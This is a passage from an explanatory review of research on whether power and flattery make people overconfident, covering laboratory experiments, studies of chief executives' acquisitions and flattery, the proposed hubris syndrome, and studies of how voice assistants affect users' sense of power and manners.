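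Again, participants who had recalled having power were more confident than those who had recalled lacking it, and they gave less weight to the advice (0.19 compared with 0.25). The high-power group's final answers missed the true fees by an average of $10,015, and the low-power group's by $8,748. See and colleagues describe the powerful as less accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.086).

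A second comparison gives clearer support. The researchers calculated how well each participant would have done by always averaging their own estimate with the advice. The low-power group's errors were $498 larger than averaging would have produced, and the high-power group's were $1,542 larger, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.013). Both groups also overestimated how many of the seven fees they had estimated to within $2,000. Averaged across the ratings they gave before and after seeing the advice, powerful participants guessed 2.84 too many and powerless ones 2.14 too many.

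This experiment had no neutral group, but the coin experiment suggests that power hurt people's use of advice, rather than that powerlessness helped it.

### Advice at work

See and colleagues also surveyed 208 people who were about to start business school, most of whom were still working full-time. Participants rated their own confidence and their power at work, including their say over pay, hiring and firing. About four coworkers per person then rated how open that person was to other people's opinions. The researchers left out ratings from bosses and subordinates.

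People with more power were more confident, with a correlation of 0.42. But people rated both their own power and their own confidence, so those who describe themselves generously would tend to score high on both. Coworkers rated how much each person took advice, which avoids this problem, but the correlation with power was only −0.09, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. It became a significant −0.12 only after the researchers adjusted for gender, how long the coworkers had known the person, and how good a leader they thought the person was.

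The last adjustment is reasonable, because coworkers who like somebody may praise everything about them. Still, a result that appears only after adjustment is less secure than one visible without it. Coworkers also strongly associated good leadership with taking advice, so powerful people who refuse advice to look like leaders may look less like leaders as a result.

In a smaller study of 63 undergraduates, See and colleagues measured the sense of power with four items from the Personal Sense of Power Scale, such as "I can get others to do what I want". Students who felt more powerful tended to give advice less weight (a correlation of −0.33). Neither good nor bad mood explained this relationship, which agrees with Fast and colleagues' finding about betting.

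Real power does not always make people ignore advice. Managers who see their power as a responsibility take more advice than managers who see it as an opportunity, because they value advice more, not because they are less confident. This is a reason to expect power over a chatbot to affect people differently from power over staff. A manager who ignores her employees may see them suffer for it and have to answer to them. The café owner owes her chatbot nothing, so any feeling of power it gives her comes without the responsibility that leads some managers to take advice.

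### Explaining how a zipper works

Most people believe they understand how a zipper works until someone asks them to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. They measure it by asking people to rate their understanding before and after writing out an explanation, and calculating how far the rating drops.

Körner and colleagues expected power to make the illusion larger. The social distance theory holds that power encourages abstract thinking, and someone who thinks about a sewing machine only in general terms may not notice that she doesn't know how the needle catches the thread. The researchers ran three studies with 607 participants in total, and published their predictions and planned analyses before collecting the data.

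In the first study, 163 people, nearly all students, imagined either choosing a new flatmate for their large apartment or urgently needing a room in an unattractive one. Among those who then rated their understanding of devices and explained them, self-rated understanding fell by 0.51 points in the powerful group and 0.20 in the powerless group, on a seven-point scale. The difference was just significant, but it narrowly missed significance after the researchers' planned exclusion of participants who had made little effort.

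Other participants rated how well they knew simple procedures, such as tying a tie or cooking pasta, and trained judges scored their explanations on the same scale. The powerful group rated its knowledge at 4.43, but the judges scored its explanations at 3.88. The powerless group's rating of 4.24 nearly matched the judges' score of 4.20. Körner and colleagues take this as evidence that power caused general overconfidence, although they had not planned the analysis in advance.

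More of that gap came from worse explanations than from higher self-ratings. Compared with the powerless, the powerful rated themselves 0.19 points higher, and the judges scored them 0.32 points lower. Perhaps the powerless, who had imagined needing a room, tried harder. An overconfidence score rises whether confidence goes up or performance goes down, so a chatbot user who put less thought into a test would look more overconfident without feeling surer of herself.

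The second study found no effect, even though its scenario made one group feel much more powerful than the other. The 202 participants imagined either running a student consultancy and choosing whom to interview, or applying for a job there that they badly needed. On a seven-point scale of felt power, the first group averaged 4.65 and the second 2.32. Both groups' ratings of their own understanding fell by similar amounts, though slightly less in the powerful group. The researchers wondered whether prizes for good performance had made the powerful participants concentrate harder.

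The third study offered a prize that did not depend on performance and used a questionnaire to measure the general sense of power of 242 people. Their scores were practically uncorrelated with the illusion.

Across the three studies, the correlation between power and the illusion was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.16. Power may have a tiny effect, or none, on how well people think they understand devices. Abstract thinking, the proposed mechanism, was not reliably related to the illusion either.

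Körner and colleagues suggest that power affects general overconfidence but not this illusion because having to explain a device shows people how little they know, much as the low leadership score did in the betting experiment. This can't be the whole explanation, because people first rate their understanding before they explain anything, and in the second study the powerful group's first ratings were no higher than the powerless group's.

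Still, having to explain something makes people more realistic, whether they are powerful or not. This suggests that an assistant could make users overconfident in a way unrelated to power. If the chatbot explains how the second café will make money, the owner may never discover that there is a part she can't explain herself.

Personality may also matter. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Narcissistic Leaders Are Prone to Overconfidence* describes 2016 research by Macenczak and colleagues, which found overconfidence particularly likely when highly narcissistic people felt powerful. Körner and colleagues found only weak signs of this combined effect in their second study and none in their third.

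### Recall, roles and real jobs

Doubts about the recall task apply to some of these findings much more than to others, because the researchers studied power in several ways:

- **Recall.** Participants remembered having or lacking power in the first three betting experiments, both of See and colleagues' experiments, and two of the three on illusory control.
- **Imagined roles.** Participants in Körner and colleagues' first two studies pictured themselves choosing a flatmate or a job applicant, or hoping to be chosen.
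- **Assigned roles.** Researchers gave participants high-power or low-power roles in the fifth betting experiment and in one experiment on illusory control.
- **Measured power.** The fourth betting experiment and the coworker survey asked about power in people's jobs. Two questionnaire studies, one by See and colleagues and one by Körner and colleagues, measured a general sense of power.

The evidence on advice depends most heavily on recall, because both experiments that changed people's power used it. The evidence on overconfident betting is somewhat broader. Nobody seems to have repeated either set of experiments on the scale of *Many Labs 3*, the project in which the restaurant experiment failed to replicate. Several of See and colleagues' main results also have p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, and effects with p-values in that range often shrink in larger samples.

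Lammers and colleagues provide further evidence, but it is not independent because Galinsky was one of them. In their first experiment, people who had recalled having power felt about half a point more confident on a seven-point scale than people who had recalled lacking it. A neutral group, which the researchers left out of their main analysis, scored roughly in the middle. This suggests that powerlessness lowered confidence about as much as power raised it, unlike in the coin experiment. Participants reported only how confident they felt, and there were no right answers to check their confidence against, so the extra confidence may have been justified.

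Studies of people's real jobs avoid the problems of recall, but they don't show whether power or overconfidence came first. Overconfident people are more likely to seek positions of leadership, so a survey can find overconfident managers even if managing people didn't make them overconfident. FORRT's *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* lists a successful 2026 replication by Mayiwar and colleagues, in which people with a stronger desire for status were more overconfident.

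Surveys of chatbot users would have the same weakness. If people with the most agreeable assistants were also the most overconfident, the assistants might have made them overconfident, or overconfident people might have chosen agreeable assistants.

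## Chief executives, flattery and hubris

Hubris is the overconfidence that people attribute to a leader's success, praise or office. Researchers have looked for it mainly in the prices that companies pay for one another, because an overconfident chief executive can lose hundreds of millions of dollars in a takeover, compared with a few dollars for a participant in a laboratory bet.

### Why companies pay too much

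A company that buys another usually pays a premium, which is the amount above the market price of the other company's shares. Buyers expect to earn the premium back by running the company better or combining it with their own, but they often fail. *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (Malmendier and Tate, 2007) cites an estimate that shareholders of buying companies lost over $220 billion when bids were announced between 1980 and 2001.

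Roll (1986), in *The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers*, attributed such losses to executives who misjudge what a company is worth and trust their own estimates too much. Suppose a company's shares trade at their true value of $100, and five chief executives value them at $80, $90, $100, $110 and $120. The estimates are right on average, but only the two executives who overvalue the company have a reason to bid above the market price. The one who values the shares at $120 wins by paying just over $110 and loses about $10 a share, an outcome economists call the winner's curse.

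An executive who understood the problem would treat her high estimate as a warning and lower it. In Roll's account, executives with hubris don't, because they trust their own valuations more than the market's.

Malmendier and Tate point out that an overconfident chief executive also overrates her own company, so she thinks its shares are undervalued and lenders charge it too much. She may then pass up a takeover she would have made if the company had enough cash. Overconfidence therefore clearly predicts more takeovers only in companies with plenty of cash.

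Roll's hypothesis is about the effects of hubris. It would apply equally well whether executives became overconfident in office or had been overconfident since school.

### Inferring hubris from the outside

Chief executives seldom take psychological tests, so researchers have had to infer their overconfidence from visible signs. In 1997 Mathew Hayward and Donald Hambrick studied 106 large acquisitions using three signs of hubris: the buying company's recent success, recent press praise for its chief executive, and the chief executive's pay relative to that of other top managers, which they took to indicate self-importance. Each sign was associated with higher acquisition premiums, as was a score combining all three. *Toads and acquisitions* (2008), a blog post by a former colleague of Hayward's, explains that the researchers counted favorable articles in the business press and that the premium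 rose with each one.

The link was stronger when the board was less able to object, because many directors worked for the company or because the chief executive also chaired the board. Shareholders in the buying companies lost money on average, and they lost more when the signs of hubris were stronger.

However, success and praise are only possible causes of hubris, and the researchers did not observe hubris itself. High relative pay might reflect self-importance or power over the board that sets the pay. The study therefore cannot separate the effects of praise from those of power.

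Malmendier and Tate looked instead at what chief executives did with their own money. They used an early version of this method in 2005 to study corporate investment, and later applied it to takeovers by 394 large American companies between 1980 and 1994.

The method relies on stock options, which give an executive the right to buy company shares at a fixed price, usually for ten years. If the fixed price is $20 and the shares trade at $28, she can buy shares and immediately sell them for a profit of $8 each. If she waits and the shares fall below $20, she gets nothing. Her salary and reputation already depend on the company, so a cautious person would take the money and invest it elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate classified a chief executive as overconfident if, at least once, she still held an option in its final year when the shares were at least 40% above the fixed price. Most of these executives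 had passed up far larger gains. For the typical option in this group, the shares were 253% above the fixed price, equivalent to a share price of about $71 in the example.

The overconfident group made at least one acquisition in 108 of 662 company-years (16%), compared with 343 of 3,249 (11%) for the others. Their odds of making an acquisition were 1.65 times as high (0.195 against 0.118).

Investors also disliked their bids more. In the three days around an announcement, the buyer's shares fell by an average of 0.90% relative to the market when the chief executive was overconfident, and by 0.12% otherwise. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $90 million instead of $12 million. The gap widened to more than one percentage point after Malmendier and Tate adjusted for how the company paid, whether the two companies were in the same industry, and other differences.

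The evidence on company cash is less clear. As expected, overconfident executives in cash-rich companies made more acquisitions than other executives did (an odds ratio of 1.97). But they also made more in other companies (1.55), and the two ratios did not differ reliably.

Some companies had both kinds of leader. Keith Crane ran Colgate-Palmolive for the first four years of the data, never held an option to its final year and never made an acquisition. His successor, Reuben Mark, held options to their final year and made four acquisitions in eleven years. Comparisons like this rule out the possibility that some companies simply tend both to make acquisitions and to have leaders who hold options that long, but they do not show that running Colgate made Mark overconfident. In their main measure, Malmendier and Tate treat overconfidence as a fixed trait, so their study provides very little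 evidence of how leaders became overconfident, though it is good evidence of what overconfident leaders do.

### Flattered chief executives

*Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) examined whether chief executives who receive more flattery and agreement become surer of their own strategic judgment, and whether they then stick with failing strategies. Of all the research on people in power, this study comes closest to the situation of someone with a deferential assistant.

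The researchers surveyed the chief executives of American companies with sales above $100 million in January 2001. The final sample had 451 chief executives who had held the job for at least a year and stayed for at least three more. The researchers also surveyed people in a position to flatter the chief executives, such as managers the executives had spoken to in the past year and outside directors who sat on the same boards, and 3,135 of these people replied.

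The survey asked potential flatterers how often in the past year they had given the chief executive a compliment that slightly exaggerated his or her insight on a strategic issue. They reported doing so 3.64 times on average, and expressing more agreement on strategy than they felt 3.31 times. In earlier interviews, one manager recalled praising a chief executive for leading his company through a rough patch, without mentioning that industry conditions had been improving at the time and could have been the main reason for the recovery.

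The chief executives' reports closely matched the flatterers', which suggests that both groups remembered accurately. But the researchers asked the chief executives about compliments in general and the flatterers about exaggerated ones. If the two counts rise and fall together, the study may be measuring the effect of all praise, deserved or not.

Park and colleagues measured overconfidence by asking each chief executive to rate their own strategic judgment and leadership against those of other chief executives, on a scale from "well below average" to "perhaps the best". The overconfidence score was this self-rating minus the average rating from the potential flatterers, who rated the same chief executive in their own questionnaires. In Moore and Healy's terms, this kind of overconfidence is overrating yourself relative to other people.

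The researchers then tracked how much each company changed its strategy over the next two years. They looked at its debt, the range of businesses it was in, and its spending on advertising, research, plant and overheads.

Chief executives who received more flattery and agreement were more overconfident (a correlation of 0.24), and their companies changed strategy less (−0.29). Overconfidence made the most difference when a company was doing worse than its competitors, which is when a change would usually be most useful. Companies that changed less later performed worse.

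A correlation of 0.24 is modest. Flattery accounts for only about 6% of the variation in overconfidence among these executives.

The last step in the chain is dismissal. Park and colleagues estimate that, among poorly performing companies, a one-standard-deviation increase in flattery made the chief executive 64% more likely to lose the job. This figure depends on every earlier link in the model, from flattery to overconfidence to inaction to bad results, so it is less certain than those links. Flattery may also lead to dismissal by harming leaders' reputations. PsyPost's *Flattery can harm leaders' reputations and their organization* describes seven studies in which people judged leaders who rewarded flattery to be naive and less competent, though the studies relied partly on hypothetical scenarios.

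### How flattery works on people who should know better

Park and colleagues draw on earlier research to explain why many chief executives do not see through flattery. People readily recognize flattery when somebody else receives it, but are less suspicious when they receive it themselves. When complimented, they search their memories for past successes that confirm the compliment. If they have heard the same praise before, they question it less and overestimate how many people share the opinion. They also scrutinize praise less when it comes from an expert, and chief executives see other senior managers as experts.

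Some managers use more sophisticated flattery, such as disguising it as a request for advice or first mentioning a club or political party they have in common with the chief executive. Among poorly performing companies, flattery held back strategic change more when it was more sophisticated.

Park et al. asked how often colleagues had told the chief executive about problems with performance, the strategy or the competition. Flattered chief executives heard as much bad news as the others, so flatterers hiding bad news does not seem to explain the results. They seem to have known the facts but drawn the wrong conclusion, perhaps by blaming the industry or the people who carried out the plan.

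This result suggests that more information may not cure overconfidence. A chief executive can read an accurate report on falling sales and still think the strategy is sound, because everyone she respects has told her she has good judgment.

### Flattery without extra power

Most studies of leaders cannot separate the effects of flattery from those of power, because powerful people receive more flattery. Park and colleagues come closer than most. Everyone in their sample was a chief executive, so holding that office cannot explain the differences between them.

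Most of the flatterers also worked outside the company, so the chief executive could not fire them or set their pay. Excluding the subordinates did not change the results. Chief executives still have some power over outsiders, though. A well-connected one can recommend people for seats on other boards, and outsiders flatter in the hope of such favors.

In the published correlations, chief executives' overconfidence was much more strongly related to flattery (0.24) and favorable press coverage (0.22) than to any measure of their power. If power made chief executives overconfident, those with more of it should have been more overconfident. But overconfidence had almost no relationship with company size (0.02), board independence (−0.04) or years in the job (0.07), and only a faint one with the chief executive's freedom to act (0.09). None of these four correlations is clearly different from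 zero in a sample of 451.

| Characteristic of the chief executive's situation | Correlation with overconfidence |
|---|---|
| Flattery and agreement from colleagues | 0.24 |
| Favorable press coverage | 0.22 |
| Social status among business leaders | 0.19 |
| Company's recent performance | 0.18 |
| Freedom to act | 0.09 |
| Years in the job | 0.07 |
| Size of the company | 0.02 |
| Independence of the board | −0.04 |

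Comparing chief executives with one another cannot show what happens to somebody who goes from no power to a lot. They all already had a great deal of power, and any effect of power may have reached its limit long before they took charge of a large company.

Social status is a more serious rival explanation. Chief executives with seats on prestigious boards, elite degrees and exclusive club memberships received more flattery and were also more overconfident. Status might have caused both, and the main statistical model does not include a direct effect of status on overconfidence. The published correlations are enough to check this. Adjusting for status reduces the correlation between flattery and overconfidence from 0.24 to about 0.19, so most of it remains.

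Favorable press coverage seemed to make chief executives cling to their strategies, but the effect disappeared once Park and colleagues accounted for flattery from peers. Executives praised by journalists also receive more praise from their peers, and the peers' opinion seems to matter more. Part of the effect that Hayward and Hambrick attributed to the press may therefore have come from peers' flattery.

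The study cannot separate praise from agreement, because the two went together so closely that the researchers combined them into a single score. It also shows little about obedience, since every chief executive has subordinates who carry out orders. Nor can it show whether flattery would have the same effect on people who hold no office.

### The hubris syndrome

A more dramatic theory is that power can change a leader's personality. In 2009 David Owen, a neurologist and former British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed a "hubris syndrome" after studying a century of American presidents and British prime ministers. In *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen* (2010), Owen described it as "inextricably linked to the possession and exercise of power" and said that it tends to fade when the leader no longer holds power.

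Selten (2023), in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, sets out the 14 criteria. Nine overlap with established personality disorders: narcissistic, antisocial or histrionic. The other five are supposed to be unique to the syndrome:

- identifying so completely with the nation or organization that its interests seem the same as one's own
- speaking of oneself in the third person or using the royal "we"
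- an unshakable belief that one will be vindicated in court
- restlessness, recklessness and impulsiveness
- being so convinced that a course is morally right that practicality, cost and outcome no longer seem to matter.

A leader qualifies by having three of the 14 symptoms, including at least one of these five. This threshold is low, and two leaders could qualify without sharing any symptoms.

The bigger problem is making the diagnosis. Leaders with the syndrome are very unlikely to submit to an examination, as Selten acknowledges, so doctors cannot interview them and compare diagnoses. They have to work from biographies, speeches and news reports, whose authors usually know how events turned out. Whether a gamble looks courageous or reckless in a biography therefore depends on whether it succeeded.

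The syndrome is also hard to distinguish from narcissism that a leader already had before gaining power. Owen admits that he and Davidson did not know how the two were related. Selten thinks most of these leaders functioned well before they gained power, because it is difficult to win elections while openly despising everyone. But a narcissist with ordinary political skills could hide his contempt until he no longer needed votes, so contempt that first appears in office may not have been caused by power.

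Researchers have looked for more objective signs in language. Leaders they considered hubristic used "we" more often relative to "I", and researchers have since trained computer programs to distinguish the speech of hubristic leaders from that of other leaders. These programs learn from leaders whom people have already labeled hubristic or not, so they cannot show that the labels are right. A prime minister also has good reasons to say "we" when speaking for a government.

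Supporters of the idea disagree about whether hubris syndrome fades after leaders lose power. Owen says it tends to, while Selten reports anecdotal evidence that the lack of self-criticism often persists. If the syndrome did fade reliably, that would be the best reason to think holding office causes it, since a lifelong narcissist should stay narcissistic in retirement. But Selten knows of nobody who has systematically followed such leaders after they left office.

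The theory also predicts that hubris grows with time in office. Selten considers heads of government at very high risk after eight to ten years and wants a worldwide ban on serving longer. The chief executives in Park and colleagues' sample had served for about eight years on average, and those who had served longer were hardly more overconfident. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because ordinary overconfidence is much milder than the syndrome, and the worst-affected executives may have lost their jobs before the survey.

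Selten's proposal to follow successful young politicians and businesspeople from before they gain power would be a much better test, because it would at least show what they were like beforehand.

### Were they overconfident before they got the job?

The most damaging objection to all the research on chief executives is that companies may choose people who are already overconfident. Suppose a firm has 50 bold managers and 50 cautious ones, all equally able. The bold managers take big gambles, and ten of them get spectacular results. Only two of the cautious managers do as well. If the board considers only these twelve, it will probably choose a bold one. Chief executives would then tend to be bolder than other managers, even if nobody became overconfident in office.

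This would explain why chief executives as a group are overconfident, but it explains less well why some are more overconfident than others, since they all went through a similar selection process. Park and colleagues also had two years of self-ratings for 313 of their chief executives, and their results held after they adjusted for each person's overconfidence before the year in which they measured flattery. The laboratory experiments that assigned power at random avoid the selection problem, though the power they assigned was trivial.

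A vain chief executive may also select her flatterers, seeking out people who praise her and putting them on the board. The findings held after Park and colleagues adjusted for how often chief executives started conversations with lower-status colleagues, how many directors had joined since the chief executive took over, and separate measures of narcissism and of the need for deference. They could still be wrong if something the researchers did not measure made executives both more conceited and more attractive to flatterers during the same year. Only an experiment that varied the flattery could rule that out.

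Researchers can also follow the same people over time. Billett and Qian argued in 2008 that managers credit an early successful takeover to their own ability and then make worse ones. If so, success in office creates overconfidence. But luck would produce a similar pattern, because managers whose first deal went unusually well will tend to do less well next time even if their confidence has not changed.

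### When confidence is justified

A chief executive with a brilliant record has some reason to trust her judgment. This objection applies most to Hayward and Hambrick's study, which treats recent success as a sign of hubris. A well-run company might sensibly pay more for a badly run one, since it has more to gain from fixing the problems. The best reply is that shareholders lost more when the signs of hubris were stronger, which one would not expect if the confidence were deserved.

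Malmendier and Tate tested the objection more directly. If executives kept their options because they knew something good about the company that investors did not, they should have profited by waiting. Malmendier and Tate calculated what the executives would have earned by cashing in a year earlier and putting the money into an index of large American companies. On average, the executives gained nothing by waiting. The link between keeping options and making takeovers was also clearest among those who lost by waiting.

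In Park and colleagues' study, executives' private ratings from their own colleagues had almost no correlation with how much they were flattered (−0.03). A chief executive who was better than her colleagues realized would score as overconfident. But a group of underrated strategists should have gone on to do well, and the flattered executives tended to keep strategies that were failing.

### Other reasons for holding on to options

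Besides being overconfident, executives might hold an option too long because they enjoy risk, put off paperwork or want to delay taxes. Malmendier and Tate considered each of these other explanations. People who enjoy risk have no particular reason to prefer paying for takeovers in cash, as the option-holders did. Most of the option-holders had made other changes to their personal investments in the two years before the option's final year, so they were not simply putting things off. Wanting to delay taxes would not give them a reason to buy another company.

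Greed doesn't explain the acquisitions either. A chief executive who knowingly makes bad deals to build an empire at the shareholders' expense should want as little of her own money in the company as possible, but the option-holders kept theirs in.

To check their results, Malmendier and Tate also searched the business press for articles that described chief executives as "confident" or "optimistic", or as "cautious", "frugal" or "steady". Executives the press called confident were more likely to hold their options too long, and this measure gave similar main results. Two measures this different are unlikely to share a flaw, though journalists may call an executive confident partly because she keeps buying companies.

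Malmendier and Tate concede in a footnote that one could call these executives "simply 'stupid'" rather than overconfident. They prefer "overconfident" because the mistakes all ran in the same direction, with the executives expecting too much of the future. The review *The dark and bright sides of hubris* points out that management researchers use the word hubris for a wide range of things, and the executives in these studies may not all have had the same fault. Those who held their options too long expected too much of their companies, while the flattered ones thought too highly of themselves. The flattered executives are also the only ones for whom researchers measured what other people had been telling them.

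## Voice assistants that take orders: do users feel powerful?

Chief executives receive obedience, agreement and praise together, so it is hard to isolate the effect of each. In the years when researchers studied them most, Siri, Alexa and similar voice assistants offered little besides obedience. They played a song or set a timer without commenting on whether it was a good idea. If being obeyed by a machine is enough to make people feel powerful, as Fast and Schroeder suggested it might be, users of these assistants should feel powerful.

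However, voice assistants often followed orders poorly, and users who have to repeat themselves may not feel powerful. In *Splurging with Alexa*, Park, Han and Sela describe the assistants as rigid, prone to misunderstanding and limited to fairly predictable exchanges. When they asked 100 consumers whether talking to an assistant was more taxing than talking to a person, the average answer was 4.96 on a seven-point scale, where 4 was neutral.

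Current chatbots serve users better than older voice assistants did, because they understand far more of what people ask for and can carry out long tasks. But they also argue, give advice and work on their own, which makes them less like servants. Results from the older assistants could therefore overstate or understate how powerful chatbots make users feel.

### Power and pizza

*Alexa, order me a pizza!* (Tassiello, Tillotson and Rome, 2021) examined the role of feeling powerful in voice shopping. All the participants owned voice assistants, but none used one in the experiments. Instead, they read a short description and imagined placing an order.

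In one experiment, 226 people imagined ordering a pizza through the assistant, did the usual recall task, and then rated how willing they would be to buy the pizza. Those who had recalled having power averaged 5.3 on a seven-point scale, whether the pizza was basic or gourmet. Those who had recalled lacking power averaged 4.7 for the basic pizza and 4.3 for the gourmet one.

In this experiment, the feeling of power came from a memory of another person, not from the assistant. At most, the experiment shows that people who already feel powerful are more willing to shop by voice. Even that is uncertain, because no group ordered by phone or on a website, and people who feel powerful might be more willing to buy pizza by any method. There was also no neutral group, so the difference may have come from feeling powerless, which could have put people off.

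Another experiment addressed the question more directly by measuring how powerful people felt. Tassiello and colleagues asked 241 people to imagine buying either a bottle of juice or a bottle of champagne through an assistant, then gave them an eight-item power questionnaire. The juice buyers scored higher than the champagne buyers (5.5 versus 4.8) and were more willing to go through with the purchase. The researchers conclude that people feel more powerful when they use an assistant for simple purchases, and that this makes them more willing to buy.

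But all the participants imagined using an assistant, so the difference in felt power must have come from the drink. Perhaps an easy errand makes people feel capable, and buying juice in a shop would have had the same effect. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether their effects are specific to voice assistants.

Some of the published figures also look wrong. One coefficient is given as −0.36, which is impossible because it falls outside its own 95% interval of 0.30 to 0.60. The two means and two standard deviations for felt power are also the ones given for how much attention people pay when buying the drink, except that the means are swapped. This may be a copying error, but it makes the result harder to rely on.

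### A butler and a buddy

In *Can the Internet of Things Persuade Me?*, Kang, Kim and Wang (2022) varied how deferential a machine was and then asked about power. They built a phone app with a virtual agent, and 334 Americans used it to plan a dinner and order the groceries. For half of them, the agent looked like a butler, spoke politely and called them "master". For the other half, it dressed casually and called them "friend" or "buddy". The researchers also told some participants that the app controlled a smart fridge and others that it controlled a whole smart home, although the task was the same.

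Participants then placed a slider between −100, meaning that the machine had all the power, and 100, meaning that they had it all. The butler's users averaged 62 and the buddy's users 55, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.16). The picture changed when Kang and colleagues separated the fridge from the home:

| Agent | App for a smart fridge | App for a smart home |
|---|---|---|
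| Butler | 57 | 67 |
| Casual companion | 62 | 49 |

In the smart home, people who used the butler felt more powerful than those who used the buddy (p = 0.005). With the fridge, there was no reliable difference. The researchers had predicted this pattern, which makes it more credible than a subgroup result found afterwards. The effect is still small. The article gives its size as 0.20, but the test statistic implies 0.02, so the combination of role and setting accounted for about 2% of the variation in people's ratings.

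The table also suggests that the butler's appeal explains only part of the difference between the two agents. Moving from the fridge to the home raised the butler's average by 10 points and lowered the buddy's by 13. People may have disliked the idea of an overfamiliar program running their house at least as much as they enjoyed having a butler. The experiment did not include an agent with no particular manner, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

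Users saw less contrast between the agents than the butler and buddy roles suggest. On a scale from servant (1) to friend (7), the butler's users rated their agent 3.12 on average and the buddy's users 3.81, so even the buddy fell slightly on the servant side of the midpoint. People may see any program that does their shopping as a servant, whatever it calls them, in which case changing its manners would make little difference. The average power rating across the whole experiment was 59, so most users thought they had more power than the agent.

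This is the best evidence here that a machine's deference can affect how powerful people feel, but the slider measured how much power they felt over the app. A person can feel in charge of her fridge without feeling any more able to influence her coworkers. Kang and colleagues did not ask about influence over other people, and participants used the app only once.

During the task, the app displayed a short health message and offered to add blueberries and broccoli to the order. Users who felt more powerful found the message less of a threat to their freedom, and those who felt less threatened responded to it better. This differs from the usual picture of power, since people who felt powerful in See and colleagues' experiments gave less weight to advice. People who feel in charge of an adviser may accept suggestions more easily because doing so does not feel like giving in. However, participants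 rated their power after deciding whether to add the broccoli, so those who felt pressured by the message may have given lower ratings as a result.

### When the machine acts on its own

Assistants that do more without being asked could make people feel less powerful. Schweitzer and Van den Hende (2016), in *To Be or Not to Be in Thrall*, varied how autonomous a smart product was. More autonomous products made people feel disempowered, which made them less willing to adopt the products, though being able to intervene reduced the problem. In five later experiments with almost 2,000 consumers, marketing researchers reported that people were much less willing to adopt an AI shopping assistant with high autonomy, and that their sense of power helped explain why.

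This complicates any simple prediction about current AI. If the café owner's assistant reorders the coffee beans, picks a new supplier and tells her afterwards, it does more for her than a program that waits for each instruction, but she may feel less in charge of her café. A chatbot that drafts letters on request is closer to the old voice assistants, since she still decides what to ask for and what to send.

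### What powerful users bring with them

Some people feel powerful in general, even before they buy a smart speaker. In *Facing Alexa, the powerful lower their guard*, Uysal, Bezençon and Alavi (2020) surveyed 396 owners about their sense of power, how humanlike their assistant seemed, and their worries about personal data. Owners who saw their assistant as more humanlike worried less about privacy if they had a high sense of power, but more if they had a low one.

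The researchers suggest that powerful people feel they can control a humanlike machine, as they feel they can control people, and so see less danger in it. They did not measure that feeling of control but drew the idea from an earlier experiment by Kim and McGill, in which giving a slot machine a face made it seem less risky to people who felt powerful and riskier to people who felt powerless. The effect in the survey was small (a coefficient of −0.138), and two of the three measures of the statistical model's fit were below the usual standards.

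In this study, users bring a sense of power to the assistant, and it changes how they respond. The survey also recorded how often people used their assistants, but the paper does not report whether heavier users felt more powerful. Even a positive correlation would not show that using an assistant makes people feel powerful, because people who already feel powerful might simply enjoy giving orders.

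The same three researchers later looked at possible harms. In *Trojan horse or useful helper?* (Uysal, Alavi and Bezençon, 2022), they surveyed 238 British owners of smart speakers twice, six months apart, and then ran a field experiment with 601 Alexa users. People who thought their assistant had a mind of its own trusted it more, and greater trust went with greater satisfaction. But they also tended to see the assistant as a threat to human identity. For example, they agreed more that it made them worry about their place in the world.

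In the second study, people who felt this threat reported less "AI empowerment", which was in turn associated with lower well-being. The three questions used to measure empowerment were about people's confidence in handling Alexa and protecting the data it collected, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that someone felt powerful.

The disempowering effect was also slight. Trust and threat had opposite effects, and the overall correlation between seeing a mind in Alexa and feeling empowered was 0.04, which is practically zero. The experiment varied what people learned about privacy and whether the researchers asked them to change their settings. These steps weakened the link between threat and disempowerment among people who had owned the device for longer, though the evidence was weaker for one of the three. That result is useful for designing privacy notices, but because the experiment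 didn't vary how humanlike Alexa was, it doesn't show whether a humanlike servant makes its owner feel weak or strong.

In the interviews that preceded these studies, one user said that Alexa gave her more free time and seemed to be supporting her. This is personal power, which a dishwasher can also provide, and a user can have it without feeling like a master.

### Being curt with Siri

People worried about voice assistants long before chatbots became common, usually about their effect on manners. James Gaskin, an information systems researcher at Brigham Young University, became interested when his five-year-old daughter began demanding jokes from Alexa. He told her to say "please", which the device couldn't handle. Burton and Gaskin (2019) then surveyed and observed 274 people for *Thank You, Siri*, comparing their politeness towards assistants with their politeness in general.

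The Salt Lake Tribune's *Yelling at Siri or Alexa doesn't make you a jerk* (2019) reports that researchers found no relationship between how people treat voice assistants and how they treat others. Some of the people angriest with Siri scored among the highest for being nice to children and pets. The researchers had expected the opposite, according to BYU's *Are Siri and Alexa making us ruder?* (2019). They studied only young adults and thought children might be affected more.

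The result is evidence against a strong link between the two kinds of rudeness. A sample of 274 gives about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.17, so the study would probably have detected a correlation as large as the 0.24 between flattery and overconfidence among chief executives. It would miss a correlation of 0.10 more than half the time.

Voice assistants could affect their users even if the correlation between how people speak to the device and how they treat others is zero. Suppose everyone who buys a smart speaker becomes slightly ruder to their family, by the same amount, however they speak to the device. Curt users would then be no ruder to their families than polite ones, so the correlation would be zero. To detect this effect, researchers would have to compare owners with similar people who don't own a speaker, or follow the same people from before they bought one.

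The study found no relationship, which is also slightly surprising. One might expect polite people to be polite to everything, which would produce a positive correlation even if assistants changed nobody. Perhaps people keep their manners towards machines separate from their manners towards people. Or the measures may have been too crude, since participants reported their own kindness. If giving orders did make people less aware of how others see them, the users it affected most would have the most trouble reporting the change.

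Curt commands are weak evidence that users feel powerful. Assistants at the time worked better without "please" and "thank you", so a short command may have had no more to do with dominance than typing two words into a search engine. Burton and Gaskin studied manners, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they measured users' sense of power.

Burton's explanation is that people can be mean to a machine without consequences, whereas a person is likely to get angry. If so, users stay polite when they expect a reaction to rudeness. Many powerful people are surrounded by people who are afraid to react, so it would be more revealing to test how users treat a waiter or a junior colleague than how they treat people in general.

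### More generous with Alexa?

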